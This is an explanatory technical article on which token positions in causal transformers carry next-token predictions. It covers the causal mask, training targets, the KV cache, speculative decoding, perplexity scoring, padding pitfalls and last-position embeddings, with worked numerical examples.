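# Which token positions carry next-token predictions in causal transformers, and how to read them out

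## Tokens, positions and layers in a causal transformer

A causal transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and outputs, for each token, a probability distribution over the token that follows it. The GPT and Llama families of language models work this way. Another common name for these models is "decoder-only", because the original transformer had an encoder and a decoder, and a causal transformer is roughly the decoder alone (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

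Such a model can also score a whole text using the chain rule of probability. The probability of a three-token text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. The network estimates each factor as the probability of token t + 1 given tokens 1 to t.

### From text to one vector per position

This example assumes that the prompt "The capital of France is" makes five tokens, one per word. Each model has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into vocabulary items, and it does not always cut between words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's tokeniser splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Many tokenisers also put a special token at the beginning of the text, which moves every word one position to the right. The example leaves that token out, so "The" is at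 position 1 and "is" at position 5, the last position.

The tokeniser turns each token into an index, which the model uses to look up a row in its embedding matrix, a learned table with one row per vocabulary item. That row, the token's embedding, is a list of d numbers. The lookup does not depend on context, so "capital" gets the same row here as in a sentence about investment. The model has to receive information about word order separately. In the simplest scheme, it adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position number. Other models add position information inside the attention step of every layer.

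The width d is the same throughout the model. In the original transformer it was 512. The Gaperon model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

Each layer then updates the vector at each position. The vector that the model holds at position t after layer ℓ is a hidden state, written here h(t, ℓ), with h(t, 0) for the starting embedding and L for the number of the top layer. Laid out with positions as columns and layers as rows, the hidden states for the prompt form a grid, with the input at the bottom and the predictions at the top:

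| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | of token 2 | of token 3 | of token 4 | of token 5 | of token 6 |
| Layer L | h(1, L) | h(2, L) | h(3, L) | h(4, L) | h(5, L) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 1 | h(1, 1) | h(2, 1) | h(3, 1) | h(4, 1) | h(5, 1) |
| Embedding | h(1, 0) | h(2, 0) | h(3, 0) | h(4, 0) | h(5, 0) |
| Input token | The | capital | of | France | is |

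For a model of Gaperon's size, five words produce 33 rows of hidden states, or 165 vectors in total. Published diagrams differ in orientation. Lincroft and colleagues, for instance, give each position a row and each layer a column.

### What a layer does

A layer changes a column in two steps, and both of them add something to the vector that is already there:

m(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention output at position t

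h(t, ℓ) = m(t, ℓ) + MLP output at position t

The vector m is the intermediate result halfway through the layer. Before each step, the model rescales the step's input (the normalisation described below), but it adds the step's output to the unscaled vector.

Each attention and MLP step adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the state at any layer in a column is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the steps so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this sum its usual name, the residual stream, and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but a later layer can read a vector that a much earlier layer added. That vector stays in the sum unless some later layer adds its negative. The embedding of "is" is therefore still one of the terms in h(5, L), though it may be a small one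 or another component may have cancelled it.

**Attention** moves information between columns. To update the fifth column, for example, the model computes a query from that column's current vector. It also computes a key and a value from the vector in every column the fifth can attend to, including itself. Each query, key and value is computed by multiplying a vector by a learned matrix. A column's score is the dot product of the query with that column's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The model then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another learned matrix to bring it back to width d, and adds it to the fifth column's vector.

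One such set of matrices is an attention head, and each layer runs several heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable things. The queries and keys determine which columns the information comes from. The value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. In the example, some head might put most of its weight on column 4 and so carry information about France into column 5. That information is computed from column 4's hidden state one layer down, which by the middle of the model can hold much more than the word "France".

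**The MLP** (multilayer perceptron, often called a feed-forward network or FFN) processes each column separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually makes it wider, from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. Each layer has its own weights, which it applies to all five columns.

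As Jurafsky and Martin note, attention is the only component of a layer that takes input from other columns. So if the word "France" in column 4 affects the prediction after "is" in column 5, its influence must have passed through at least one attention head in some layer.

### The causal mask

The causal mask prevents a column from drawing on columns to its right, which attention as described so far would allow. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) defines the mask as a table with one entry for each pair of positions, equal to 1 if the source position is less than or equal to the receiving position and 0 otherwise. Where the entry is 0, the model replaces the attention score with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the weight on that column is exactly zero, and the remaining weights still sum to 1.

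For example, suppose that at position 2, "capital", one head computes the scores 1, 2, 4, 0 and 3 for positions 1 to 5. Without a mask, "of" at position 3 would get about 64 percent of the weight. The mask sets the last three scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives 27 percent of the weight to "The" and 73 percent to "capital" itself.

For the whole prompt the mask leaves these columns open:

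| Position | Token | Columns open to it | Token that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 1 | capital |
| 2 | capital | 1, 2 | of |
| 3 | of | 1, 2, 3 | France |
| 4 | France | 1, 2, 3, 4 | is |
| 5 | is | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | not in the input |

The same rule holds in every head of every layer, so information from later tokens cannot reach a column indirectly through other columns. Column 3 can receive information from column 2, but column 2 contains information only from columns 1 and 2. Phuong and Hutter state the general result that the outputs at positions 1 to t depend only on the inputs at positions 1 to t. Replacing "France" with "Italy" leaves every hidden state in the first three columns unchanged at all layers, but may change those in the fourth and fifth columns.

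The mask limits which columns may feed which, but it does not force the model to process the prompt from left to right. A state in layer ℓ needs only states from layer ℓ−1, so the computer can fill in all five columns of a row at once, then move to the row above.

### From the top layer to a probability

After the top layer the model turns each column into a prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this last stage as a single formula, which in the notation used here reads:

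p(next token | tokens 1 to t) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(t, L)))

From the inside out, the symbols are these.

- h(t, L) is the hidden state at position t after the top layer, a vector of d numbers.
- norm is the final normalisation. In its classic form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 uses a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, record.
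- W_U is the unembedding, a learned matrix with one row of d numbers for each vocabulary token. Its product with the normalised state is a list of scores, one per vocabulary token, and these scores are the logits.
- softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities.

Any procedure that applies the unembedding to a hidden state has to account for the normalisation. Current models normalise the input to each step but not the residual stream itself, so the stream reaches the top unscaled and needs one extra normalisation before the unembedding. Doubling h(t, L) leaves the logits practically unchanged because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so the prediction depends on the direction of the state rather than its length.

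Each logit is the dot product of the normalised state and that token's row of W_U. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vocabulary had only three tokens and the fifth column gave "Paris" a logit of 5, "Lyon" 3 and "the" 2. The softmax would return probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave them unchanged. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely.

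Since the top state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, a logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a predicted token's score into contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would give 157 such terms for "Paris" in the fifth column. The split is exact only if one treats the scaling in the final normalisation as a fixed number, because that scaling depends on the whole sum.

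The formula applies the same normalisation and the same W_U at every position, so one pass over the prompt yields five distributions: one over what follows "The", one over what follows "The capital", and so on up to the full prompt. Finding a prediction at every input position confused participants in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for thirteen philosophy graduate students without a background in machine learning.

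A column starts as a representation of its own token and ends as a prediction of the next one. In column 4, the bottom vector is the embedding of "France", and the top vector should produce its largest logits for plausible continuations of "The capital of France", such as "is" or a comma. Jurafsky and Martin similarly say that the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the highest layers, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token. They don't specify a layer where this change happens. Reading the intermediate states requires separate methods, the simplest of which is the logit lens.

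"Represents the following token" is shorthand, because the stream at one position also holds information about neighbouring tokens, which attention brings in and stores in other directions of the same space. This is partly why Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors "embeddings", a word that suggests each vector contains information only about its own token.

The word "unembedding" is similarly misleading, because it suggests that the unembedding matrix reverses the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Training moves this model's predictions towards the frequencies with which one token follows another, so "Barack" yields a high score for "Obama". If the unembedding reversed the embedding, the model would instead return the token it had just received. Larger models also contain this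 direct path, and their layers add to its output.

In many models, the unembedding matrix W_U is also the embedding matrix. The direct path's score for "Obama" after "Barack" is then the dot product of their two embeddings, and "Barack" after "Obama" gets the same score, apart from the effects of normalisation and position. The direct path therefore cannot encode which word comes first, so the layers have to encode that order.

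## Why the last position supplies the next token

One pass over "The capital of France is" produces five distributions, one per token, and a program that generates text uses only the fifth. This often puzzles newcomers. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *(first token generation puzzle)Why does transformers take the last dimension as output*, a user gave Llama 2 7B an eight-word prompt that came to 11 tokens. The model returned logits of shape 1 × 11 × 32,000 (one text, 11 positions and 32,000 vocabulary items), and the generation code used the eleventh row. The user had expected a twelfth row for the new token.

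For an 11-token input, row 11 of the output predicts token 12. Rows 1 to 10 predict tokens 2 to 11, which the user had typed. A twelfth row would need a twelfth input token, and it would predict token 13. So every position carries a next-token prediction, but only the last position predicts a token that is not in the input yet.

### Training with targets shifted by one

The offset comes from training. The training program takes a text of T tokens and shifts it one place to the left to make the targets, so the target at position t is token t + 1. In the words of *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about GPT-2, the model's outputs are "shifted forward by one position relative to the inputs". The loss that training reduces is a sum over positions:

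loss = − Σ log p(token t + 1 | tokens 1 to t), for t = 1 to T − 1

Each term is a cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The term is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. By the chain rule, the terms sum to minus the log-probability of the text given its first token.

For the example prompt, with invented probabilities:

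| Column | Tokens it can use | Target | Probability of target | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | capital | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 2 | The capital | of | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | The capital of | France | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 4 | The capital of France | is | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| 5 | The capital of France is | none in the input | – | – |

The loss is 12.53, or 3.13 per target. Column 5 has no target only because the example stops there. If a training text continues with "Paris", that token becomes the target for column 5, and training adjusts the weights to make it more probable.

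The last column therefore gets no special treatment in training or generation. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal model as one function f that takes a sequence and returns a token. Its outputs on a text are f(x₁), f(x₁, x₂) and so on up to f(x₁, …, xₙ). Generation appends the last of these to the text and applies f again. The model can do this for prompts that were not in its training data because training applied the same weights to many prefixes whose next token was available.

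Training needs the logits at every position that has a target. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* reports that in a small model, the table of these logits can take ten times as much memory as everything else combined. The paper's method avoids storing the full table. Each loss term is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the logit of the correct token, so the program can keep a running sum instead. It still has to compute a prediction for every target, whereas generation needs only one per step.

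### Earlier states do not depend on later tokens

As stated in the previous section, the outputs at positions 1 to t depend only on tokens 1 to t. To prove this, we show by induction over layers that every state h(t, ℓ) depends only on tokens 1 to t.

At layer 0, the state h(t, 0) is the embedding of token t, plus, in some models, a vector that depends only on the position t. No other token affects it.

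If the claim holds for layer ℓ−1, it also holds for layer ℓ. The attention step at position t takes its query from h(t, ℓ−1) and its keys and values from h(1, ℓ−1) up to h(t, ℓ−1), because the mask excludes later positions. By assumption, each of these states depends only on tokens up to its own position, so the attention output and m(t, ℓ) depend only on tokens 1 to t. The MLP and the normalisations work within position t, so h(t, ℓ) also depends only on those tokens.

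It therefore holds at every layer. The final normalisation and the unembedding also work on one column at a time, so it holds for the logits too.

Ewer and colleagues prove that the output at position i of a long text equals the output at position i of the same text cut off after token i. The proof requires the causal mask in every layer, because a single unmasked layer would let information from later tokens reach earlier positions and pass into every layer above.

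*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) extends the statement to the weights by treating them as if each position had its own copy. The output at position i then depends only on the copies at positions 1 to i. In the example, the loss term for "of" can adjust the computation only in columns 1 and 2, while the loss term for "is" can adjust it in columns 1 to 4. Column 1 therefore receives training signals from all four targets, though it predicts only one of them.

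### The whole prompt, and the cache

The last column is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives this as the reason for looking at the last position when a computation depends on the full input. However, if a text is longer than the model's context window, the maximum stretch of text it can use, even the last column can't draw on the beginning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes the state at position t as a function of the most recent Δ tokens, where Δ is the window's length.

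Suppose the generation program picks "Paris" from the fifth column's distribution and appends it as token 6. The same proof shows that the states and predictions in columns 1 to 5 don't change, so the program only has to compute column 6.

For that it needs something from the old columns, namely their keys and values in each layer, because column 6 will attend to them. It doesn't need their queries, since a column's query serves only that column's own update. So the program stores the keys and values the first time it computes them, in what engineers call the key-value cache or KV cache. The step for "Paris" then runs as follows:

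1. The program looks up the embedding of "Paris", which gives h(6, 0).
2. In each layer it computes a query, a key and a value for column 6, adds the key and value to the cache, and lets the query attend to all six keys. The MLP then updates the column.
3. It unembeds h(6, L), which gives a distribution over token 7.

*TokenGate* (2026) uses the standard names for the two phases of this process. In *prefill*, the program runs all the prompt tokens through the model in parallel and fills the cache. In *decode*, it produces one token per step, and the steps have to run in order because each one takes the previous step's token as input. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the program doesn't need to sample the prompt tokens, since the request already contains them, but it still has to compute their keys and values in every layer.

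Ewer and colleagues put the time per generated token at O(n) with a cache, where n is the length of the text so far, and at O(n²) for a model that has to recompute every column. Generating a whole text therefore takes O(n²) time with a cache and O(n³) with recomputation. But the cache takes up memory. In a model with 32 layers, where each key and each value across all heads comes to 4,096 numbers, the cache holds 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is half a mebibyte, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens fills 4 gibibytes. Many recent models reduce this by sharing keys and values between heads or compressing them.

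Real programs match the proof only approximately. *llama : greatly reduce output buffer memory usage*, a 2024 change to the widely used open-source program llama.cpp, which runs language models, reports that a token's log-probabilities shift very slightly with the other tokens in the same batch. It attributes this to the way the program updates its cache. To reproduce earlier benchmark results exactly, the developers had to keep processing the last token of each sequence even though nothing used its output. Tiny differences in an earlier column therefore don't show that information has leaked backwards.

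### What goes unused in the top block

In prefill the model fills in all five columns at every layer, but the prediction of token 6 doesn't need all of the top layer. No attention step comes after that layer, so nothing can carry its results from one column to another. What the program needs from columns 1 to 4 is this:

| Top-layer quantity in columns 1 to 4 | Needed for token 6? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
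| Input state h(s, L−1) | yes | the key and value come from it |
| Key and value | yes | column 5 attends to them, and later columns will too |
| Query and attention output | no | they update only their own column |
| MLP output and h(s, L) | no | no other column reads them |
| Final normalisation and logits | no | they predict tokens already in the prompt |

Layer L−1 must be computed in full for every column. For example, the key of column 4 in layer L comes from h(4, L−1), which includes the attention and MLP outputs of layer L−1. In a model with 32 layers, the avoidable MLP work is therefore about 1/32 of the total, or 3 percent.

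This also matters for experiments that edit hidden states. Overwriting h(4, L) with another vector changes the prediction of token 5 but cannot change the prediction of token 6. Overwriting h(4, L−1) can change both.

The logits are the more conspicuous waste. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, the size Llama 3 uses, unembedding every column produces

8,192 × 128,256 = 1,050,673,152 logits,

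about 1.05 billion, of which generation needs one row of 128,256. At two bytes per logit the full table takes 2.1 gigabytes and the single row about a quarter of a megabyte. The number of multiplications falls by the same factor of 8,192. Batches make it worse. A Hugging Face forum post, *The output dimension of models for causal LM is (batch_size, sequence_length, config.vocab_size)*, works out the cost for BLOOM, a multilingual model family with 250,880 vocabulary items. For 64 prompts of 500 tokens each, the logits take at least 14.95 gibibytes, even with the smallest models. One row per prompt would take about 31 mebibytes.

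Current inference code mostly avoids this:

- In Hugging Face's transformers library, a change called transformers' *Reducing memory usage* added a setting for how many positions to unembed, `num_logits_to_keep`, which text generation uses by default. The library has since renamed it `logits_to_keep`.
- raulchen, a contributor to the reinforcement-learning library SkyRL, proposed a similar option for its Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It unembeds only the last token unless the user has asked for the probabilities of the prompt itself.
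- In llama.cpp, the calling program marks the tokens whose logits it wants. Since the 2024 change, the output buffer has held rows for those tokens only, where it used to have room for every token in the batch.

The llama.cpp code for DeepSeek-V2 models also skips part of the top layer. It runs the layer's attention at all positions, then keeps only the positions that the caller has marked. Only those go through the MLP, the final normalisation and the unembedding. The program still does some avoidable work, because it computes queries and attention outputs for positions it then drops.

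The savings apply only when the goal is to continue the text. Scoring a finished text requires the earlier rows but not the last one.

### What happens without the mask

Suppose a developer removes the causal mask but keeps the shifted targets. Column 2 has the target "of", which is also the input token of column 3. An attention head in column 2 can put all its weight on column 3 and copy its embedding, which the rest of the model can use to produce "of". The head needs only position information to find the right column, and the same method works in columns 1, 3 and 4. The loss falls towards zero without the model learning which words tend to follow which. Column 5 has no next token to copy, so the model fails at the one position that generation uses.

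The causal mask hides every later column because hiding only the target would still leave indirect routes to it. If column 2 could attend to every column except the third, it could still get "of" from column 4, which may have copied it from column 3 one layer earlier.

A transformer can predict the next token without the mask if its input contains no later tokens. Ewer and colleagues built such a model, which they call ENTP, for encoder-only next-token prediction. It runs on "The" and predicts from column 1, then runs on "The capital" and predicts from column 2, and so on. Within each run, all columns can attend to one another. The next token still comes from the last position, which is suitable even without the mask because it can attend to all the available text, and that text does not include the answer. The mask adds efficiency, because one pass then gives valid predictions at every position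 and the cache stays valid as the text grows.

The mask may also limit what a model can compute, because earlier columns cannot be updated when later tokens arrive. Ewer and colleagues tested this with a counting task. Given n numbers, the model has to count the pairs that, when added to the last number, give a multiple of n, and then output that count modulo n. Both n and the last number change at every step, so little of what earlier columns compute stays useful. A small unmasked transformer learned the task almost perfectly, while the masked ones failed. The researchers also give a proof that a masked model would need more layers as n grows, but it depends on a conjecture they call plausible and do not prove. They note that a masked model could do the task if it wrote out intermediate steps first.

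On ordinary web text the difference was much smaller. The unmasked model reached a validation perplexity of 104.6, against 110.5 for the masked one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. Both models were small and had high perplexities, so this is weak evidence about large models. At current model sizes the extra computation would rule the design out, and Ewer and colleagues call it inefficient for practical use.

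### Prefix, masked and diffusion models

**Prefix language models** remove the causal mask within the prompt only. With "The capital of France is" as the prefix, all five columns can attend to one another, and each generated token can attend to the prefix and to the tokens generated before it. The last position still supplies the next token, so the first new token comes from column 5. Columns 1 to 4 can attend to the tokens they would have to predict, so their outputs are useless as next-token predictions, and training normally counts the loss only on what follows the prefix.

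Caching still works too, because the prefix columns never attend to generated tokens. But if a user adds a second message and the program treats it as part of the prefix, the program has to recompute the old columns. Ewer and colleagues also tried a prefix model on the counting task, with the 16 starting numbers as the prefix. It did slightly better than the ordinary masked model but still failed.

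**Masked language models** such as BERT have no causal mask and no shift. (The "mask" in their name refers instead to a special token that stands in for a hidden word.) During training, the program selects 15 percent of the tokens as targets and replaces most of them with this mask token. The model predicts each selected token at its own position, so the last column has no special role. For "The capital of (mask) is Paris", the prediction of "France" comes from column 4, which can use "Paris" to its right.

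BERT could continue the example prompt if someone added a mask token as token 6 and read column 6. This works badly for longer continuations because BERT's training data had no texts ending in a long row of mask tokens. But a model of this type can also learn to predict the next token at the last position. Ewer and colleagues retrained BERT to do this, one prefix at a time, and it learned the counting task. The position to read therefore depends on the model's training targets, not just its architecture.

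**Masked diffusion language models** generate text using BERT's type of prediction. The program places a row of mask tokens after the prompt, and the model predicts all of them in one pass. The program keeps some of the predictions, for instance the most probable ones, and runs the model again with those tokens filled in, repeating until no mask tokens remain. Token 9 may therefore be settled before token 6. Because every position can attend to every other, filling in one token can change all the states, so a plain key-value cache is no longer exact. Each prediction usually comes from the position it fills, but some diffusion models converted from causal ones keep the causal model's one-position shift and predict each masked token from the position to its left.

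## What the outputs at earlier positions are used for

Generation doesn't use the logits in columns 1 to 4 of the example prompt, but other programs need them to get the probability of each token that actually came next.

### Scoring a given text

To score a text, a program runs it through the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the actual next tokens, which gives the training loss with its sign reversed. In the four-token text "The capital of France", columns 1 to 3 score "capital", "of" and "France". With the probabilities from the training example, the sum is

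−6.91 − 0.51 − 3.91 = −11.33,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.000012. Longer texts nearly always have lower totals, so evaluators usually report perplexity, which uses the average per scored token instead:

perplexity = exp(11.33 / 3) ≈ 43.7

A model that spread its probability evenly over 43.7 tokens at every step would get the same result.

"The" has no score because no column comes before it. If the program puts a start token in front of the text, that token takes position 1 and its column predicts "The". If "The" gets a probability of 0.05, the sum falls to −14.33, but the program now divides by four, and the perplexity drops to 35.9. It drops because the average now includes a token that was easier to predict than "capital" or "France", not because the model improved. Perplexities are therefore comparable only if they cover the same tokens.

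The tokeniser matters for a similar reason, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* points out. If two models give a text the same total probability, the one that splits it into more tokens gets the lower perplexity.

A text longer than the context window has to be scored in pieces, and the measured perplexity depends on how it is divided. Hugging Face scored the WikiText-2 test set with the large version of GPT-2, which can take 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 19.44, partly because the first tokens of each block had almost no context. Using overlapping windows lowered the perplexity to 16.44. Each window after the first used 512 tokens as context and scored only the next 512.

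The same method can compare candidate answers to a question. For each candidate, the program adds up the log-probabilities of only the answer's tokens. The log-probability of the first answer token comes from the output at the prompt's last position, and that of the final answer token comes from the output at the position just before it.

### Checking a draft in one pass

Scoring can also speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes k tokens one after another, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently.

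Suppose the draft model continues "The capital of France is" with three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and "It". The large model runs on the prompt plus the draft, and the program reads four columns:

| Column | Its input token | Use of its distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | is | checks "Paris" |
| 6 | Paris | checks the full stop |
| 7 | . | checks "It" |
| 8 | It | supplies one more token if all three pass |

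In general the program reads k + 1 columns, starting from the last one before the draft. It checks the drafted tokens from left to right. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for a drafted token x, and q(x) the draft model's. (Chen and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) The rule is:

- Accept x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)).
- If x fails, discard it and everything drafted after it. Sample a replacement from max(0, p − q), rescaled to sum to 1.

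Say that "Paris" has q = 0.6 and p = 0.8. The ratio is above 1, so the program always accepts it. For the next token, suppose that only three continuations are possible:

| Token | q, draft model | p, large model | max(0, p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The program accepts the drafted full stop with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.7, so it rejects the full stop. The replacement is a comma with probability 2/3 or "and" with probability 1/3. If it is a comma, the pass has produced two tokens, "Paris" and the comma. The outputs in columns 7 and 8 are useless because they followed the rejected full stop, and the program has to drop those columns' keys and values from the cache.

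This procedure gives exactly the large model's probabilities. The program outputs a full stop with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, matching p. The draft model proposes a comma with probability 0.3, and the program always accepts it. The program rejects a proposed full stop with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and replaces it with a comma two thirds of the time, which adds 0.2. The comma's total probability is 0.5, which also matches p.

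Each pass yields at least one token and at most k + 1. Leviathan and colleagues show that if every draft token had the same independent chance α of being accepted, the average would be (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α). In the example, α is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 at the second token. If α were 0.7 for every draft token and k were 3, a pass would yield 2.53 tokens on average.

The method saves time because generating a single token leaves much of the processor idle. Most of the time goes on moving the model's weights out of memory, and the program moves the same weights whether it processes one token or four. Chen and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to draft for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Generation was 1.92 times as fast on a summarisation task and 2.46 times as fast on a programming task, where they suspect that common code patterns made the tokens easier for the draft model to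 predict.

Those tests processed one text at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured the gains in vLLM, a program that companies use to serve many requests at once. With EAGLE, which drafts tokens with small extra layers on top of the large model, the speedup on school maths problems fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 to 128. A large batch already keeps the processor busy, so work on rejected tokens adds time. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) reports that speculative decoding can slow generation.

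Liu and colleagues also found that the outputs sometimes differed from those of ordinary decoding, even when the program always took the most probable token. But ordinary decoding also varied with batch size, and its average answer was 737 tokens long at a batch size of 1 and 674 at 32. They attribute the differences to rounding and the order of operations on the processor, so this is not evidence against the acceptance rule.

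### Predictions of someone else's words

In a chat, the positions in the user's message could also yield predictions of the user's next tokens, but the chat program normally doesn't use them.

Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, looked for such predictions in models that listen and speak at the same time. At every timestep, these models take in a piece of the user's speech and produce a piece of their own, which is mostly silence while the user talks. The top layer therefore has to predict the model's own silence. To find out whether lower layers predicted the user's words, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate hidden states. These are some of the tokens they decoded from a model called PersonaPlex during a user's request to "explain their pros and cons":

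| Word just heard | Decoded from intermediate layers | User's next word |
|---|---|---|
| explain | why, how, personal | their |
| their | own, pro | pros |
| pros | and | and |
| and | con, cons | cons |

The prediction in the first row is wrong, though "explain why" and "explain how" are both reasonable guesses. The researchers picked these examples, so the table doesn't show how often the model anticipates correctly. They also measured the probability of the user's next audio token across 100 synthetic spoken requests. In intermediate layers, this probability stayed high while the user spoke and fell quickly afterwards, while in the final layers it was low throughout.

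When a user interrupted PersonaPlex in the middle of an answer, this probability took about 0.6 seconds to recover. To test whether this affected its answers, the researchers asked questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex answered 49 percent correctly without an interruption and 28 percent when the question interrupted it. The researchers then subtracted the average speaking state from the average listening state and added the resulting vector to one layer's hidden states as the interruption began. This raised accuracy to 45 percent, which suggests that the listening state matters for comprehension. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the anticipated words, because the vector may change much else in the state.

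### Reading the wrong position

If a program makes an off-by-one error and pairs the logits in column t with token t instead of token t + 1, it measures the probability the model assigns to each token repeating immediately. Such repeats are rare in ordinary text, so the usual symptom is a very high perplexity from a model that generates good text.

This error can also come from shifting the targets twice. Hugging Face's library shifts them itself, so the user should pass the input tokens unchanged as the labels. If the user shifts them first, column t gets token t + 2 as its target. The loss is too high but may look believable, and a model trained this way learns to skip words. A quick test is to run "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday" and print each column's top prediction beside its target. Once the model has picked up the pattern, the predictions and targets should match.

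The count of scored tokens can also be wrong. Hugging Face's example code subtracts one token per window to account for the shift. This is correct for the first window, but later windows begin with context, so the position before their first scored token does predict it. The mistake is harmless here because it only gives a window of 512 scored tokens a weight of 511 in the average.

Prompts in a batch have to be the same length, so programs fill the shorter ones with padding tokens. If a program pads the five-token example to eight tokens on the right, position 8 holds padding, and the logits there predict what follows padding. The prediction for the token after the prompt is still at position 5, because the causal mask prevents that position from attending to anything to its right.

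If a program reads the output at a padding position by mistake, the model typically handles a prompt correctly when it is alone or the longest in its batch, but produces nonsense when the batch contains a longer one. The program can fix this by finding each prompt's last real token, or by padding on the left so that every prompt ends at the same index. With left padding, it also has to mask the padding in attention, because the causal mask doesn't hide tokens that come before the prompt, and start the position numbers at the first real token. When scoring, it has to leave out targets that are padding.

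Chat models receive messages inside a template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, so the last word of the user's question is not the last position of the prompt. The output at the question mark may predict the marker that ends the user's turn, or the start of another sentence from the user. To get the first token of the reply, a program has to add the tokens that open the model's turn and read the output at the last one.

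Even that position may be too early for the answer. Some models start their turn with a block of reasoning, so the first prediction is the opening of that block. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026), which compares models that choose among fixed options, therefore includes in the prompt the opening of the model's turn, an empty reasoning block and a few words that introduce the decision.

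### The last position as a summary

Classifiers and text-embedding models often use the top-layer hidden state at the last position as a summary of the whole text. A classifier turns this vector into one score per class. An embedding model compares it with the vectors of other texts, for instance to find documents that match a search. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) calls using the last position the most common choice for decoder-only models, because only that position has the complete context.

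Using only the last position's output assumes that this position has collected the information the task needs. The causal mask allows this but doesn't ensure it. For example, predicting the next token after a long restaurant review may require little information about the food. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that the final token's state depends heavily on nearby tokens, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-position embeddings became much worse as texts grew longer.

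The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the states at all positions. Every part of the text then contributes directly to the summary, but each state is computed without the text that comes after it. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) left mean pooling out of its experiments on causal models because earlier work had found it biased towards the beginning of the text.

Results from models without special training often favour some form of averaging. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining positions in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 17 concepts, such as an academic tone, a simple classifier had to distinguish passages with the concept from those without it. The score was the probability that it ranked a random passage with the concept above a random one without it. A hierarchical form of pooling scored 0.780 on average, and the last position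 scored 0.764. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal chose the layer at which plain averaging worked best, which could favour averaging, but the ranking of methods was nearly the same at the other layers tested.

The last position does better when the prompt or the training leads the model to summarise the text. *ReverseEOL* (2026) prompted models for the text's meaning in one word, so that predicting the next token requires a summary. The last position then beat both plain and weighted averages on two sets of embedding benchmarks. *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, however, found that such a prompt helped but still fell short of averaging as inputs grew longer.

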